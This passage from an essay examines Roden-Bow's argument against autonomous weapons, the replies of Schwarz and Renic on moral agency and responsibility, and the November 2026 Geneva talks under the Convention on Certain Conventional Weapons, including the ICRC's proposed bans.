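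Roden-Bow might say that the gunners give the "nod" when they decide to fire. He allows that the person who gives it could be in an office on another continent. But the gunners don't know whom they will kill. If their decision still counts as the nod, it isn't clear why an officer's decision to launch the aircraft doesn't count too.

Schwarz and Renic offer a better answer. Heller had pointed to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without having identified anyone there. They reply that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it, whereas a machine can't. This is a real difference between the gunner and the aircraft, but it is less clear that it separates the gunner from the officer who launches the aircraft, since that officer also knows what it is to kill someone. The officer can't reconsider when the target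 appears, but a gunner who can't see the crossroads has little chance to do so either, and whoever laid the mine has none.

People can also treat others as a resource without autonomous weapons. Renic and Schwarz quote a description of British drives against guerrillas in the Second Boer War. The army organised these drives like a sporting shoot, with a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Heidegger's own example, human beings ran the camps, and seeing their victims and hearing them plead did not stop them from murdering them.

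Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons continue an old kind of systematic killing and sometimes intensify it. Their claim is easier to defend than Roden-Bow's, but it is about how armies will probably use the weapons, so it needs evidence about armies more than an analysis of death.

Roden-Bow's argument may not need the claim about moral agency either. If the aircraft were a full moral agent and a government sent it to exterminate a village, the government would still be treating the villagers as vermin, whatever the aircraft thought about it. If an officer spent all night agonising over the two men beside a rocket launcher before sending an aircraft with no moral agency to destroy it, he would not have treated them as stock. In both cases, the attitude of the people who send the weapon is what matters. The weapon's moral agency would matter if the "nod" had to come from the weapon,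 but Roden-Bow asks for a nod from a human being, which even a robot that was a moral agent couldn't give.

Part of Roden-Bow's concern is that killing will become too easy. He recalls Roger Fisher's 1981 proposal to implant the American nuclear codes next to a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill one man with a butcher's knife before he could kill millions. Roden-Bow wonders whether leaders who want to use autonomous weapons should face a similar safeguard. The worry about easy killing doesn't depend on Heidegger's philosophy, and Fisher's proposal wasn't about autonomous weapons.

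### The talks in Geneva

Roden-Bow wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons, as they have prohibited chemical ones. By late November 2026 they had not agreed to do so.

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on these weapons at a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. The experts will also recommend its legal form, which may or may not be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

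About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings earlier in the week. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Human Rights Watch complained that governments were putting the problem off.

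The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It had pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. In *ICRC president*, her statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026) insisted that people must keep control over how wars are fought, whatever the technology.

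The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The first ban would address part of the responsibility gap, since it is fairer to hold a commander responsible for a weapon whose behaviour he can predict. The second would prevent many of the deaths that trouble Roden-Bow, although it would not cover artillery. Governments could agree to both bans without agreeing on whether a machine could ever be a moral agent. But the convention works by consensus, so when the experts report, a single member state can block a binding agreement.
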